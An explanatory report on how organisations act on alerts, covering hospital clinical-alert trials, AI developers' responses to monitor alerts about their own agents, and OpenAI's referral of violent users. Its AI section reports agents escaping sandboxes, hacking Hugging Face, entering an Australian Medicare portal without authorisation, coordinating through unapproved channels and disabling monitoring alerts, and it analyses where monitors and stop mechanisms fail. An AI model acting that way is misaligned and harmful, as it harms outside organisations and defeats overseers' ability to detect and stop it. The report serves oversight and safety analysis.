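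### Kidney-injury alerts

Wilson and colleagues had good reason to expect their alert to help, because doctors often miss acute kidney injury, which causes no obvious symptoms, and patients who have it are much more likely to die. The alert appeared whenever a clinician who could write orders opened the patient's chart, and paused for 48 hours once that clinician agreed or disagreed with the diagnosis. Typically, seven clinicians opened each patient's chart.

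Clinicians noticed the alerts: they recorded the diagnosis for 70% of patients in the alert group and 63% in the control group, and ordered IV fluids for 38% and 35%. They were no more likely to consult a kidney specialist. The main outcome, which was death, dialysis or worsening kidney injury within 14 days, occurred in 21.3% of the alert group and 20.9% of the control group.

Contamination could have hidden a benefit. The researchers enrolled 20% more patients to allow for it, but this offsets a loss of only about a tenth of the effect. However, the difference between the groups did not shrink during the trial, which it should have done if doctors were gradually learning to spot kidney injury without alerts.

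The overall result combines hospitals with worryingly different outcomes. At the two non-teaching hospitals, 59 of 379 patients in the alert group died (15.6%), compared with 33 of 386 in the control group (8.6%). At the four teaching hospitals, deaths were slightly lower with alerts, but that difference could easily be due to chance.

Chance may also explain the extra deaths. The researchers had planned to compare hospitals, but they decided to separate teaching from non-teaching hospitals only after seeing the results, and six hospitals can be split in many ways. Patients in the alert group were also somewhat sicker at the start, and adjusting for this reduces the increase in the risk of death from 82% to 58%. But the control group's death rate matched the hospitals' rate two years earlier, so the difference came from an unusually high rate in the alert group rather than an unusually low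 one in the control group.

Wilson and colleagues tested several explanations:

- Extra fluids may have overloaded patients' hearts and lungs.
- Clinicians may have changed patients' drugs or brought in kidney specialists.
- The alerts may have reached junior staff more often than senior doctors.
- Clinicians may have been tired of other alerts.

None of these accounted for the deaths. The researchers had other possible explanations but could not test them. The alerts may have distracted clinicians from more important problems, or pushed them to act for fear of a lawsuit. Large teaching hospitals may also have safeguards, such as checks on drug doses, that catch the resulting mistakes.

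The trial had permission to enrol patients without their consent because an alert seemed to pose minimal risk. An independent board checked the results for safety four times, but it looked at the combined results from all six hospitals, so excess deaths at two small hospitals were easy to miss.

*Electronic Alert Systems for Patients With Acute Kidney Injury*, a meta-analysis, found that these alerts change what clinicians do and are linked to more dialysis, but probably do not reduce deaths by as much as 10%. Their main weakness was probably that they identified a problem without including advice on treating the particular patient. The same research group later tested a more specific alert, which appeared when a patient with kidney injury was taking a drug that could make the injury worse (Wilson, Yamamoto and colleagues, 2023, *A randomized clinical trial assessing the effect of automated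 medication-targeted alerts*). Zoler (2022), in *EHR alerts flag acute kidney injury and avert progression*, reports that clinicians stopped more of these drugs, but that only a subgroup of the more than 5,000 patients did better.

The purpose of an alert is clearer when an urgent treatment already exists. *Randomized Controlled Trials Evaluating Artificial Intelligence in Cardiovascular Care* describes a trial with 43,234 patients in which AI read ECGs for signs of a major heart attack. In the emergency department, the typical time from arrival to the procedure that reopens the blocked artery fell from 96 to 82 minutes.

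### Evidence from 2026

Yin and colleagues reviewed 28 randomised trials of systems that monitor patients for deterioration outside intensive care. None of the three types of system (predictive models, rule-based alerts and continuous monitoring of vital signs) clearly reduced deaths compared with standard care. For predictive models, the pooled odds of death were 1.22 times those under standard care, with a margin of error from 0.61 to 2.31, so the true effect could be a large benefit or serious harm. The main analysis excluded CONCERN, which included intensive care units, so the review's findings are not evidence against CONCERN's result.

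*A randomized controlled trial of artificial intelligence-based analytics for clinical deterioration* (Keim-Malpass, Ratcliffe and colleagues, 2026), one of the trials behind the estimate for predictive models, compared beds where staff could see a risk display with beds where they could not. Yin and colleagues judged the trial to be at high risk of bias because clinicians tended to move patients who seemed sicker to beds with the display. These moves, which suggest that staff valued the display, made the groups less alike and cut short the follow-up of the patients involved.

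A study of Epic's deterioration model at 11 New Jersey hospitals reported a much better result. Alerts went to rapid response teams (Perry, 2026, *RWJBarnabas AI study links early warnings to lower mortality*), and mortality among high-risk patients fell from 23.1% before the system was introduced to 18.6% afterwards (Healthcare Innovation, *RWJBarnabas Health Sees Improvements Using Epic Deterioration Index*). The odds of death fell by 24%, or by 18% after adjustment for patients' risk. Differences that the records don't capture could explain some of that 18%.

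Better evidence may come from a trial that will introduce a cardiac arrest prediction system to South Korean hospitals in a staggered, randomised order. Its protocol is *Clinical Effectiveness of AI-Based Cardiac Arrest Prediction System for General Ward Patients* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026).

### What trials seldom measure

An alert that works well in a hospital with few others may work badly in one with hundreds, and most trials don't report enough for readers to tell which kind of hospital was involved. *Design and implementation of Electronic Health Record Computerised Decision Support System (CDSS)* (Chen, Wilson and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 106 randomised trials of decision support in health records. Only six mentioned whether the hospital was running other decision support. Fourteen, or about 15% of those that tested alerts, measured alert fatigue or asked users about it.

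Of the 106 trials, 65 reported success on their main outcome, but only 46 included a clinical measure in that outcome. The rest measured only what clinicians did. Just three described any continuing checks that the software was working properly, and four reported errors in its performance. The review covers trials published up to April 2022, and about half of them also appear in Kwan and colleagues' analysis.

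### A minimum set of measures

Few organisations can run a large trial, but any organisation that acts on alerts can track the seven measures below. The figures are invented and describe a hospital that has 3,000 ward patients per quarter and uses a deterioration score. An AI company could adapt the list by replacing patients with users or agent transcripts.

| Measure | How the hospital counts it | First quarter | A year later |
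|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Share of ward patients who get a score every hour | 97% | 82% |
| PPV | Share of alerts about patients who deteriorated or needed urgent treatment | 20% | 21% |
| Time to acknowledgement | Median time until someone answers the alert | 12 minutes | 4 minutes |
| Time to action | Median time until someone assesses the patient in person | 35 minutes | 50 minutes |
| Appropriateness of overrides | Share that two clinicians judge correct, in a random sample of 100 | 88% | 74% |
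| Outcome | Deaths and cardiac arrests per 1,000 ward patients, including those without alerts | 14 | 14 |
| Harm from false alerts | Patients harmed by unnecessary tests or treatment, in a random sample of 100 false alerts | 3 | 6 |

Staff now acknowledge alerts faster, but they take longer to reach the patient and more of their overrides are wrong, so they are probably clicking alerts away to clear the screen. A manager who saw only the time to acknowledgement would wrongly think that the programme had improved. The PPV has hardly changed, which suggests that the alerts are no worse. The hospital should look first at staffing and at how many other alerts its nurses receive.

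The fall in coverage is urgent and may be easy to fix. Nearly a fifth of patients no longer get hourly scores, perhaps because a ward has changed its software. Measures based on alerts would not reveal this, because a patient without a score never triggers an alert.

The rise in harm from 3 to 6 cases could easily be due to chance, so the hospital should review a larger sample before it changes the threshold. It should also read the cases, because six unnecessary blood tests would matter much less than six severe drug reactions.

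The unchanged rate of 14 deaths and cardiac arrests per 1,000 is the hardest figure to interpret, because it amounts to 42 events in a quarter and chance alone could move that number anywhere between about 29 and 55. The score could be preventing several deaths each quarter without any visible change in the rate. To find out, the hospital would need a comparison group and more data, either from several years or from other hospitals. The comparison group is easiest to create before launch, by randomly choosing which wards get the alerts first.

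## How AI developers respond to alerts about their own models

The evidence on how AI developers respond to alerts about their own models is much weaker than the evidence from hospitals, which have tested some of their alerts in trials. It comes mainly from the companies' own accounts of incidents. OpenAI has published detailed accounts of several incidents from 2026. In the most serious one, staff investigated an alert two weeks before the damage occurred and let the agents continue.

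### Monitoring before the summer of 2026

In March 2026, OpenAI said it monitored nearly all the work of its internal coding agents, which write and run software for its staff. A separate model read each transcript, including the agent's *chain of thought*, the reasoning a model writes out before it acts. SecurityBrief New Zealand reports that, in the first five months, about 1,000 of tens of millions of transcripts led to a moderate-severity alert, which went to the company's safety oversight and security response teams. None led to an alert of the highest severity, which OpenAI reserves for rare and serious behaviour such as coherent scheming (the deliberate pursuit of hidden aims).

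A thousand alerts in five months is fewer than seven a day. At ten minutes each, one person could review a day's alerts in just over an hour, so fatigue was probably not a problem. Many of the alerts came from staff deliberately testing the system.

A low number of alerts is reassuring only if the monitor misses little. OpenAI's evidence that its monitor missed little was that it had flagged every case employees reported on their own, as well as others they had not. That test is easy to pass, because employees can report only behaviour they have noticed, and an agent that hid its actions would be the hardest to notice. The monitor also read transcripts only after the agents had acted.

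### The Hugging Face breach

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack, and the agents were supposed to be cut off from the internet. The dates below come from OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and the technical report OpenAI published the same day.

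| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team sees an agent using an unapproved channel for messages and reaching the internet without permission |
| 27 June | A security tool raises an alert. Staff trace it to a hacking evaluation, and on-call staff advise that the run need not stop |
| 5 July | Agents have overloaded an internal service. After another alert, staff discover that agents had taken control of the service, and take it offline |
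| 7 July | Hacking evaluations resume |
| 8 July | Agents reach the internet again |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the attack without knowing who was behind it |
| 17 July | OpenAI, as a customer, asks Hugging Face whether the attack affected OpenAI's data |
| 19 July | A new alert leads OpenAI to start stopping the evaluation |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects its agents to the attack and tells Hugging Face |

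Three failures let this happen. OpenAI's best monitors did not cover the evaluation, staff who got an alert let the run continue, and what one team knew did not reach the people in charge.

### Missing monitors

OpenAI did not run its chain-of-thought monitors on this evaluation. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company had concentrated them on its internal agents and on the training of its most advanced models, which it considered the riskiest work. The evaluation ran in a sandbox, an isolated virtual computer meant to contain the agents' actions.

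OpenAI had also switched off some safeguards because a filter that blocks hacking would hide how well a model can hack. That is a good reason to remove a filter, but not a monitor that only reads the transcript and alerts someone. Such a monitor wouldn't have changed the agents' scores unless someone decided to stop the run.

Limited monitoring capacity may also have contributed. The News International's *How did OpenAI miss its own agent going rogue?* summarises a Reuters investigation in which four people familiar with OpenAI's testing said the tests sometimes produced more data than the monitoring could handle. OpenAI said the Reuters report contained several inaccuracies.

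After the breach, OpenAI assessed how its current monitoring system would have handled the agents' activity. It concluded that the system would have caught the first relevant activity and paged the security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. This kind of replay tests whether a monitor detects a problem, but not how people would have responded to the page. It may also overstate the monitors' performance, because OpenAI had used what it learned from the incident to improve their detection of the same behaviour. OpenAI gave no false-alarm rate for the replay, so it is hard to tell how much attention the security team would have given this page among others.

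OpenAI's security tool had raised an alert on 27 June, 14 days before the break-in began, so the company already had more warning than one extra day would provide.

### The decision not to stop

Unlike many hospital alerts, the alert of 27 June prompted an investigation. The investigators correctly traced it to agents in the evaluation and found that the agents were communicating through an internal service and using it to reach other systems. The on-call staff nevertheless advised that there was no need to stop the run.

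OpenAI does not give the on-call staff's reasons. Signs of hacking probably looked normal to them because the evaluation told the agents to hack something. However, the staff had evidence that the agents had gone beyond the software they were supposed to attack. OpenAI says that the staff "advised", but does not say who made the final decision.

Stopping that one run might not have prevented the breach, because agents from several runs later took part in it. But it would have given OpenAI two weeks to work out why its agents were behaving like this. OpenAI writes in one of its two accounts that early signals "should have triggered an earlier response", and in the other that they "could have".

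### What the July responders didn't know

By 5 July, two groups at OpenAI had seen agents sending messages through an unapproved channel: the team that noticed it in late May and the staff who investigated the June alert. According to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for the July response did not know about the channel or understand why the communication between agents mattered.

They therefore treated the problem as a security breach. Staff closed the route the agents had used, revoked the agents' credentials and rebuilt the service. These repairs were sensible, but they did not change the models' behaviour, and the agents found another way out a day after evaluations resumed. If the leaders had known the problem had been going on for six weeks, they might have kept the evaluations off until someone had studied the agents' behaviour as well as the software flaw.

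The late-May team may not have known whom to tell. OpenAI acknowledges that such behaviour doesn't fit neatly into the usual categories of safety or security incident, and that recognising it can take specialists from several teams. A researcher who sees an agent leaving notes for other agents might reasonably treat it as a curiosity or a bug.

OpenAI needed days to shut everything down after it understood what had happened. It stopped the active hacking evaluations soon after investigating the alert of 19 July. But it did not report that all work involving the main model's family had stopped until 23 July, and on 29 July staff found one more version still running.

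### The Australian Medicare portal

In another case from the same summer, an OpenAI agent researching public spending on medicines gained unauthorised access to a portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, on 18 June and opened some non-public files. OpenAI did not discover this until 11 August, during a review of its models' past activity, and did not tell the Australian government until 10 September, according to Mediafax's *OpenAI suspendă activitățile de antrenare ale celor mai avansate modele AI*. Australian authorities said that the agent had not accessed anyone's personal data.

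OpenAI took 54 days to discover the incident and another 30 to give notice of it. Better monitoring might have shortened the first delay but would not have shortened the second, because OpenAI already knew by then. It may have needed the time to establish which files the agent had opened. In the Hugging Face case, OpenAI notified the company on the day it made the connection, but Hugging Face was already investigating an attack and could confirm the details.

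During those 30 days, unless the portal's operators had found the weakness themselves, they could not fix it or look for damage. The case was one of many, and by late September OpenAI had notified dozens of outside organisations that its agents had got around their security controls or affected their systems in other unwanted ways. OpenAI expected its review to take months.

### The August rules

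After the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI paused *reinforcement learning*, training in which a model learns from rewards for its results, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. It also changed how it handles alerts. OpenAI describes the new process as follows:

1. Small detectors check the model's internal activity at every token (a word or part of a word) that it produces.
2. They pass possible problems to automated investigators, which use more computing power and examine the agent's actions, its available reasoning and the whole sequence of events.
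3. If the system identifies a likely violation of a critical security boundary, it pages the safety, security and research teams at any hour.
4. If those teams cannot conclusively show within 30 minutes that the alert is false, they are expected to pause the activity.

The first two stages work like the two-stage filters described earlier. OpenAI estimates that the monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as the work it monitors. OpenAI now requires this monitoring for all reinforcement learning and evaluations that involve tools, for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models behind the Hugging Face breach. For its more advanced Astra models, the requirement covers every use with tools. These rules would have required monitoring of the evaluation that went wrong in July.

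In June, the run continued because nobody thought there was enough reason to stop it. Under the new 30-minute rule, a run with a severe alert stops unless someone can show that the alert is wrong. The staff who investigated in June could not have shown this, since they had confirmed that the activity was real.

A simple calculation shows why this default makes sense even if most alerts are false. Suppose, as an invented example, that pausing a run costs $200,000, while letting a real breach continue costs $20 million on average. If a pause prevents that damage, it is worth the money whenever the chance that the alert is real is above

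200,000 ÷ 20,000,000 = 1%

A responder who waits until a breach seems more likely than not is requiring a probability 50 times too high. The calculation leaves out the longer-term harm from false alarms. Researchers whose experiments keep stopping for no reason may press for a higher alert threshold or find ways to keep their work out of the system.

The rule has some gaps. It covers only the most severe alerts, so it depends on the system rating each alert correctly, and OpenAI does not say how the system would have rated the one in June. OpenAI aims to send the alert within 30 minutes of its monitoring detecting the activity, and the responders then have another 30 minutes to decide. An agent could keep working for an hour after detection without anyone breaking the rule. The people deciding also include the research team, which knows the experiment best but loses the most from a pause.

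### Who may stop and restart a run

On 26 August, OpenAI also promised to define which kinds of behaviour staff must escalate, which teams must respond, and who decides on pausing work, isolating systems, notifying outsiders and restarting. The behaviours that might require escalation included unapproved coordination between agents, so the late-May team would have had a rule to follow under this plan.

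The power to restart an evaluation may matter as much as the power to stop it. In July, OpenAI stopped its hacking evaluations but resumed them within two days, before it understood what the agents had been doing. Requiring approval for a restart would help only if the approver asks for evidence that the cause is gone and has no deadline that depends on the decision. In its August accounts, OpenAI says that someone must approve a restart but does not specify that person's role.

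For some long-running internal agents, OpenAI lets the person using the agent decide how to respond to an alert. According to OpenAI, a monitor it introduced in July watches the whole course of the agent's work and can pause the session and prompt the user to look more closely. The user can then let the agent continue if the alert was false. Pausing the agent first is safer than letting it carry on while the user decides. But the user wants the task finished and may click through the alert, as most of the paid testers in Anthropic's experiment did with a dangerous command.

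OpenAI tested this monitor by replaying a small set of earlier cases in which the model had misbehaved. Because the monitor itself pauses the session, a replay covers more of the response to an alert than it did in the Hugging Face case, but it still leaves out the user's decision.

### 20 September

The new rules were soon tested. On 20 September, an agent reached an outside chatbot during a training run that was supposed to have no access to the live internet. The monitoring worked well, but people did not stop the run for about another two and a half hours. This estimate is based on the intervals between the main events given in TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026).

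| Event | Time since the previous event | Total time |
|---|---|---|
| The agent reaches the outside chatbot | – | 0 |
| The monitoring system raises an alert | Up to 15 minutes | 15 minutes |
| A human reviewer acknowledges it | 3 minutes | 18 minutes |
| Someone stops the run by hand | About 2.5 hours | 2 hours 48 minutes |

About 90% of the total delay came after a person acknowledged the alert. Instant detection would have saved at most 15 minutes, while pausing the run 30 minutes after the acknowledgement would have saved about two hours.

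OpenAI had expected the run to stop automatically, but it didn't. Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) reports OpenAI's explanation that this caused confusion about whether the run should have been stopped at all. The reviewer may have assumed that the system had already dealt with the problem, or staff may have seen that the run was still going and concluded that the alert did not meet the threshold for a stop. Either way, the automatic stop seems to have made the human response worse than it might have been without one, because people relied on it and it didn't work.

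The 30-minute rule should have prevented this if the alert was in the most severe category, which the expected automatic stop suggests it was. Doan reports in *Another OpenAI sandbox fails, agentic AI system gains internet access* that the reviewer acknowledged the alert on Slack within three minutes. A company that measured only the time to acknowledgement would have rated this response excellent.

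OpenAI's later analysis found that agents had reached outside services in other cases too, and Mediafax reports that the monitoring system had not given all of these cases the expected severity. In some, it treated an agent's failure to get the information it wanted as a sign that the agent had failed to get out of the sandbox, even though the agent had contacted outside systems. This confuses whether an agent got out with whether it found anything useful. An escape matters even when the agent finds nothing, because the next agent to get out may find more.

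The case also undermined OpenAI's *safety case* for the training run, its documented argument that the work was safe enough to do. Business Standard quotes OpenAI as saying that the argument assumed that the model could not reach the live internet and that monitoring would detect any attempt that succeeded. The first assumption was wrong, and the other cases show that the second was at best partly right. Neither assumption covered the response after detection, which failed.

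Once the seriousness of the case was clear, OpenAI paused all training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models until it had confirmed the fix and done more security testing. It also decided not to resume training the model involved. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety nonprofit Nightingale, told Doan that the question was whether OpenAI would find the root cause or apply a "Band-Aid" and restart as soon as possible. Training resumed on 1 October with the models cut off from the internet, according to The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель*. Removing internet access blocks one kind of escape but doesn't explain why people took so long to act.

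### Control Room

In November, OpenAI announced Control Room, a system that gives people and monitors a single way to stop research work. Raj (2026) describes how it works in *Stopped in 35 secs*. Each research job gets an identification number when it starts. When the job requests output from a model, the software running the model checks with Control Room whether that number is still authorised. A monitoring system or a researcher can end the job through Control Room, and the software then rejects all further requests from that job.

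This takes at most 35 seconds. The delay occurs because the software stores recent authorisations briefly so that it does not have to run a new check for every request. OpenAI says it is working to reduce the delay to zero.

OpenAI put the stop switch in the software that runs the models because its research code is spread across many projects and changes often. A safety feature that relied on each experiment to shut itself down would fail whenever someone wrote an experiment badly. The central software changes less and handles every request in much the same way. A single switch would also have helped in July, when OpenAI needed days to find and stop all the work that used the model family behind the breach.

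Control Room is also designed to *fail closed*, so if it breaks down or someone attacks it, models refuse every request until it is working again. When OpenAI announced the system, this already applied to research on its most advanced models, and the company planned to extend it to the rest within days. A fault in Control Room stops everyone's research, so OpenAI has to keep the system very reliable or its researchers will want a way around it. The Insider reports that the company constantly checks for models running outside the system.

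CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research* points out that the 35 seconds begin only when Control Room receives the order to stop. On 20 September, the long delay came before anyone gave that order. A faster switch will make little difference if people remain unsure whether to stop a run.

Control Room could make a large difference if the monitor triggers the stop itself, which The Insider says it can do. On 20 September, a working automatic stop would have cut off the agent's access to the model about 15 minutes after the agent first got out, instead of nearly three hours after. OpenAI says it aims to make shutdown fully automatic for severe problems.

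Automatic stops will sometimes be wrong, and OpenAI has not published how often it has used Control Room or how many false alerts led to a stop, according to CIOL. A mistaken stop in research is usually easier to accept than a mistaken treatment in a hospital, because the company loses time and computing power but can run the job again, while a doctor cannot undo a harmful dose. Mistaken stops would be harder to accept if one faulty monitor stopped hundreds of jobs at once.

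Stopping the model doesn't stop everything the agent has started. CIOL notes that the underlying research process can keep running without the model. A program that the agent had already started on another company's computers could also continue. After stopping an agent that has broken out, staff therefore still have to find and remove what it left behind.

### When agents weaken the monitoring

In October, OpenAI disclosed that agents working on two internal coding tasks had weakened a system that flags misbehaviour by the company's models and had turned off some of the system's alerts. Ghaffary (2026), in *Agents turned off alerts, weakened system that flags AI misbehavior*, reports that the company had no satisfying explanation for the agents' behaviour and was assessing whether its models have a wider tendency to avoid monitoring.

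The agents may not have intended to escape oversight, since an agent told to finish a job may remove whatever gets in its way, including an alarm. Whatever the motive, fewer alerts reach people, and the absence of alerts looks like good news. This differs from a hospital's sepsis score, which can also stop working without anyone noticing but isn't switched off by the patients it monitors.

An organisation can check regularly that its alerts still arrive. If staff stage a harmless violation every day and no alert arrives, they know that something is wrong before a real violation happens. OpenAI's August plan includes automated tests of this kind, as well as tripwires meant to catch agents that stray. It would also help to stop agents from changing the systems that monitor them, for example by requiring a person outside a coding task to approve any change it makes to an alert.

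### Other developers and evaluators

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, responded faster to a similar problem. On 28 July, its security monitoring detected unusual data transfers during evaluations that involved OpenAI's models. According to OpenAI, the institute stopped the related evaluations, isolated the machines and contained the activity within about an hour of detection. OpenAI took about two and a half hours to stop a single run on 20 September. The two cases are not closely comparable, though, and OpenAI had disclosed the Hugging Face breach a week before the institute's alert, which gave the institute an advantage.

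Anthropic's agents have also escaped a test environment and hacked three organisations, TechSpot reports. After news of OpenAI's first incident, an audit of 141,006 evaluation runs led to Anthropic's disclosures, according to The Next Web. As with the Medicare portal, people discovered the incidents by reviewing old records, a method that can show how often agents misbehaved but comes too late to stop them.

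On 19 July, an alert from OpenAI's security tool led the company to its agents' activity, and OpenAI's monitor later caught the case of 20 September. The Next Web is therefore too harsh on OpenAI when it concludes that automated detection had not found a single breakout at either company. However, it fairly criticises how often the companies have relied on audits and on outsiders who noticed something odd.

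The companies' responses are hard to compare because their figures cover different things. The Anthropic figures described earlier, such as the miss rate of Claude Code's auto mode and the share of synthetic attacks that its monitors flag, measure detection. OpenAI's incident reports give the times when people received alerts and acted on them, and its slow responses are known largely because it reported them. A fair comparison would need both kinds of figure from each company, and the same from Google DeepMind, whose models Doan also lists among those involved in recent breaches. The number of breaches a company has disclosed is a poor substitute, since it depends partly on how hard the company looked and how much it chose to publish.

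Developers also make their customers responsible for responding to some alerts. OpenAI monitors many of the agents that other companies build with its models. For some types of request, its system can block the agent. For others, it can alert the customer but does not stop the agent, and OpenAI warns in its instructions for developers that setting up alerts does not turn on automatic stopping. If a customer overlooks that warning, its agent could keep working all night while alerts go unread. To prevent this, the customer has to put someone on call or write software that stops the agent when an alert arrives.

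## How AI companies decide what to do about flagged users

When an alert concerns a user instead of a model, an AI company may have to decide whether to tell anyone outside it. A needless report can send police to an innocent person's home, and failing to report a real threat can lead to deaths. OpenAI's process is the best known, largely because of a case in which the company banned a user but did not tell the police.

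### From a flag to a decision

After an automated tool flags a conversation, OpenAI's reviewers need to read it in context, since a novelist and a would-be attacker can type the same sentence. If they see signs of serious real-world harm, they pass the case to investigators, who assess the risk against set criteria. Mental health and behavioural experts help with difficult cases.

Each possible action has its own threshold. The table combines OpenAI's description with measures it announced in October 2026, which CNA reported in *OpenAI to limit weapons information for teens on ChatGPT in violence-prevention push*.

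| Action | Threshold | Who finds out |
|---|---|---|
| None | Reviewers judge the case low-risk or within the rules | Nobody |
| End the chat | The user seems to be fixating on violence | The user |
| Pause the account | Several such chats | The user, and the parents if the user is a teenager |
| Ban the account | The user has seriously broken the rules | The user, who can appeal |
| Report to the police | An imminent and credible risk of harm to others | The police |

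ChatGPT can end a chat automatically, which works as a warning before any human review.

AI companies ban users for what they have already done, but whether to report someone to the police depends on what that person might do next. A user who breaks the rules as a joke may be harmless, so a company can't decide whom to report just by picking out the worst violations.

### What happened at Tumbler Ridge

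In June 2025, OpenAI's automated tools flagged a ChatGPT account, and human reviewers examined it. The company banned the account for violating its rules on violence but did not tell the police, because it had not identified "credible or imminent planning". On 10 February 2026, the account's owner killed eight people, six of them children, at home and at a secondary school in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. The attacker also died.

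OpenAI has confirmed its part in these events. It has also confirmed that the attacker had a second account, which it found only after the attacker's name became public. OpenAI's system for catching banned users who return had missed the attacker.

The Decoder's *OpenAI staff debated alerting Canadian police about violent ChatGPT logs* summarises a Wall Street Journal report on a debate inside OpenAI about a user who had described gun violence over several days. About a dozen employees discussed the posts and some urged senior managers to contact the Canadian police, but management decided against it. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, apologised in a letter in April 2026 for not alerting the police. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI knew. It chose not to call the police* (2026), the letter did not acknowledge that employees had recommended doing so.

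Mother Jones' *ChatGPT helped “sadistic” school shooter build 3D-printed weapons* (2026) reports that the attacker moved to the second account soon after the ban and kept discussing violence there. In October, the FBI arrested a person who allegedly helped plan the attack in private messages on another platform. That person has pleaded not guilty. If the allegation is true, even a perfect review of the ChatGPT conversations would have missed part of the planning.

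### The threshold and who set it

In June 2025, the system detected the case and alerted people, who took it seriously enough to ban the user. The dispute is about the threshold for reporting a user to the police and who should set it.

Press accounts differ on what divided the staff. The Decoder writes that some employees saw a warning of possible violence, while The Next Web writes that they saw signs of an imminent risk. If they thought violence was only possible, they may have agreed with management about the evidence but wanted a lower threshold. If they thought it was imminent, they believed the case already met the existing threshold.

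Canadian politicians also disagree about what went wrong. Marc Miller, the federal culture minister, said that OpenAI had a reporting protocol and "just made an egregious human error", according to Global News' *B.C. calls social media ban for kids ‘promising’* (2026). David Eby, British Columbia's premier, argued that companies cannot be trusted to set their own thresholds. OpenAI's explanation fits Eby's view better. The company says it would report the account under its new criteria, which suggests that the problem was the old criteria and not only how they were applied.

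Requiring a threat to be imminent excludes many dangerous people. The attack came more than seven months after the ban, so managers who thought in June that violence was not imminent may have been right. The requirement works badly for someone who plans slowly, especially if the company then bans the account and can no longer see what that person writes.

OpenAI failed to detect the second account. If it had found the account, staff would have had another chance to decide, with the added evidence that someone banned over violence had come back and was still discussing it. Such a return would be a reasonable trigger for a new investigation.

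### OpenAI's new criteria

On 26 February 2026, OpenAI wrote to Canadian ministers that it had made its referral criteria more flexible to cover users who may pose an imminent risk even if they never discuss the target, means and timing of an attack in ChatGPT. Global News' *OpenAI says Tumbler Ridge shooter would be flagged to police today* quotes the letter, in which OpenAI said it would refer the June account to the police if it discovered the account now. The company also promised direct contacts with Canadian police and regular reviews of the thresholds in its automated systems.

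The letter dates the change to "several months ago", and OpenAI did not answer Global News' questions about the exact date. If the change came before the attack, the June account may have met OpenAI's new criteria while there was still time to report it, but nobody had gone back to check. A company that lowers a threshold should therefore also apply the new one to its recent cases. The federal government asked OpenAI for such a review after the attack, and the AI minister's office later said the company had carried one out, according to Narcity's *B.C. attorney general seeks Criminal Code change*.

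OpenAI made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement in the third quarter of 2026. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says 200+ Referrals, Adds Teen Weapons Limits* (2026) notes that the company gave no breakdown, and Rijo's *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* (2026) notes that it gave no earlier figure for comparison. Readers therefore can't tell from the number whether the new criteria led to more reports, or how many were justified. OpenAI plans to publish its first Community Safety Report in early 2027 and an update every six months, according to Engadget's *OpenAI adds stricter limits for teens asking about firearms*.

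### Governments and courts

Canada had no law requiring AI companies to report threats at the time of the attack. Federal ministers summoned OpenAI to Ottawa in February and said afterwards that they were disappointed. BetaKit's *Evan Solomon will meet Sam Altman as OpenAI faces pressure* reports that Solomon, the AI minister, said after OpenAI's letter that he had not yet seen a detailed plan for carrying out the company's promises. Eby called the promises "cold comfort" and asked for a national reporting threshold that would apply to every company.

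In June, the federal government introduced Bill C-34, the Safe Social Media Act. It would require chatbot companies to intervene when users express a wish to commit violence or harm themselves, and to publish safety plans that a new regulator would oversee. It would not require them to tell the police, and British Columbia's attorney general criticised the bill for leaving out a reporting threshold. Miller replied that a duty to report was a separate step and might not be needed, since OpenAI already had a protocol.

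Even the duties in the bill might not apply until about the end of 2028. Officials said the bill could take a year to pass and the regulator another 18 months to set up, according to CNA's *Canada's move to rein in AI chatbots*. Prime Minister Mark Carney said in September that Parliament would address AI safety in the autumn, but Karadeglija (2026), in *Parliament to address AI safety, Carney says after Tumbler Ridge ChatGPT reports*, could not establish whether he meant this bill or a new one.

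British Columbia and the local school board sued OpenAI in California on 21 September, joining families and survivors who had already brought claims. The province wants the company to pay for a new school and mental health services and to release the chat logs, according to *OpenAI annonce des restrictions plus strictes sur les informations liées aux armes*. The case rests on a "duty to warn", a legal principle best known for requiring some therapists to act when a patient threatens someone. Sharma (2026) notes in *B.C. sues OpenAI* that no court has applied this duty to an AI company.

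The comparison with therapists has limits. In CityNews' *Expert warns of incorrect flagging amid OpenAI standard review* (2026), the computer scientist Kevin Leyton-Brown points out that a psychiatrist forms an opinion of a patient during the conversation, whereas a chatbot just has the conversation. The objection is weaker in this case because OpenAI's staff read the conversations and formed an opinion in June 2025.

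### Arguments against a lower threshold

Most people who describe violence to a chatbot will never attack anyone, so lowering the threshold for reporting users mostly adds false reports. Leyton-Brown notes that similar errors did harm in the past, when automated searches for child abuse images flagged parents over bath-time photographs and no-fly lists barred innocent travellers.

Suppose a lower threshold produces 1,000 extra reports to the police, two of them about people who will carry out an attack unless stopped, and the police stop one of the two. Whether preventing one attack justifies 998 needless reports depends largely on what the police do with them. Checking existing records intrudes somewhat on an innocent person's privacy, but a visit by armed officers could terrify someone in a mental health crisis or end in violence. OpenAI has said that it weighs the risk of violence against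 privacy and the distress of needless police involvement, according to Israel National News' *OpenAI employees warned about Canada shooting suspect months ago*.

Reporting could also discourage people from seeking help. Someone frightened by their own violent thoughts might tell a chatbot about them and accept its suggestion to call a crisis line, but say nothing if they expect to be reported. Others might move to a chatbot that nobody monitors. This effect is hard to measure because people who decide not to confide in a chatbot leave no record of that decision.

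Companies also argue that the police couldn't cope. A YouTube executive told the Southport Inquiry, a British public inquiry into a 2024 attack on children, that it would be impractical to report all the hate speech the site removes, according to LBC's *Police would be ‘inundated’ if YouTube reported all hate speech, inquiry hears*. That is a good argument against reporting everything, but OpenAI reports far less than that. If it made ten times as many referrals, police worldwide would still receive only about 22 a day, although a few forces might receive most of them.

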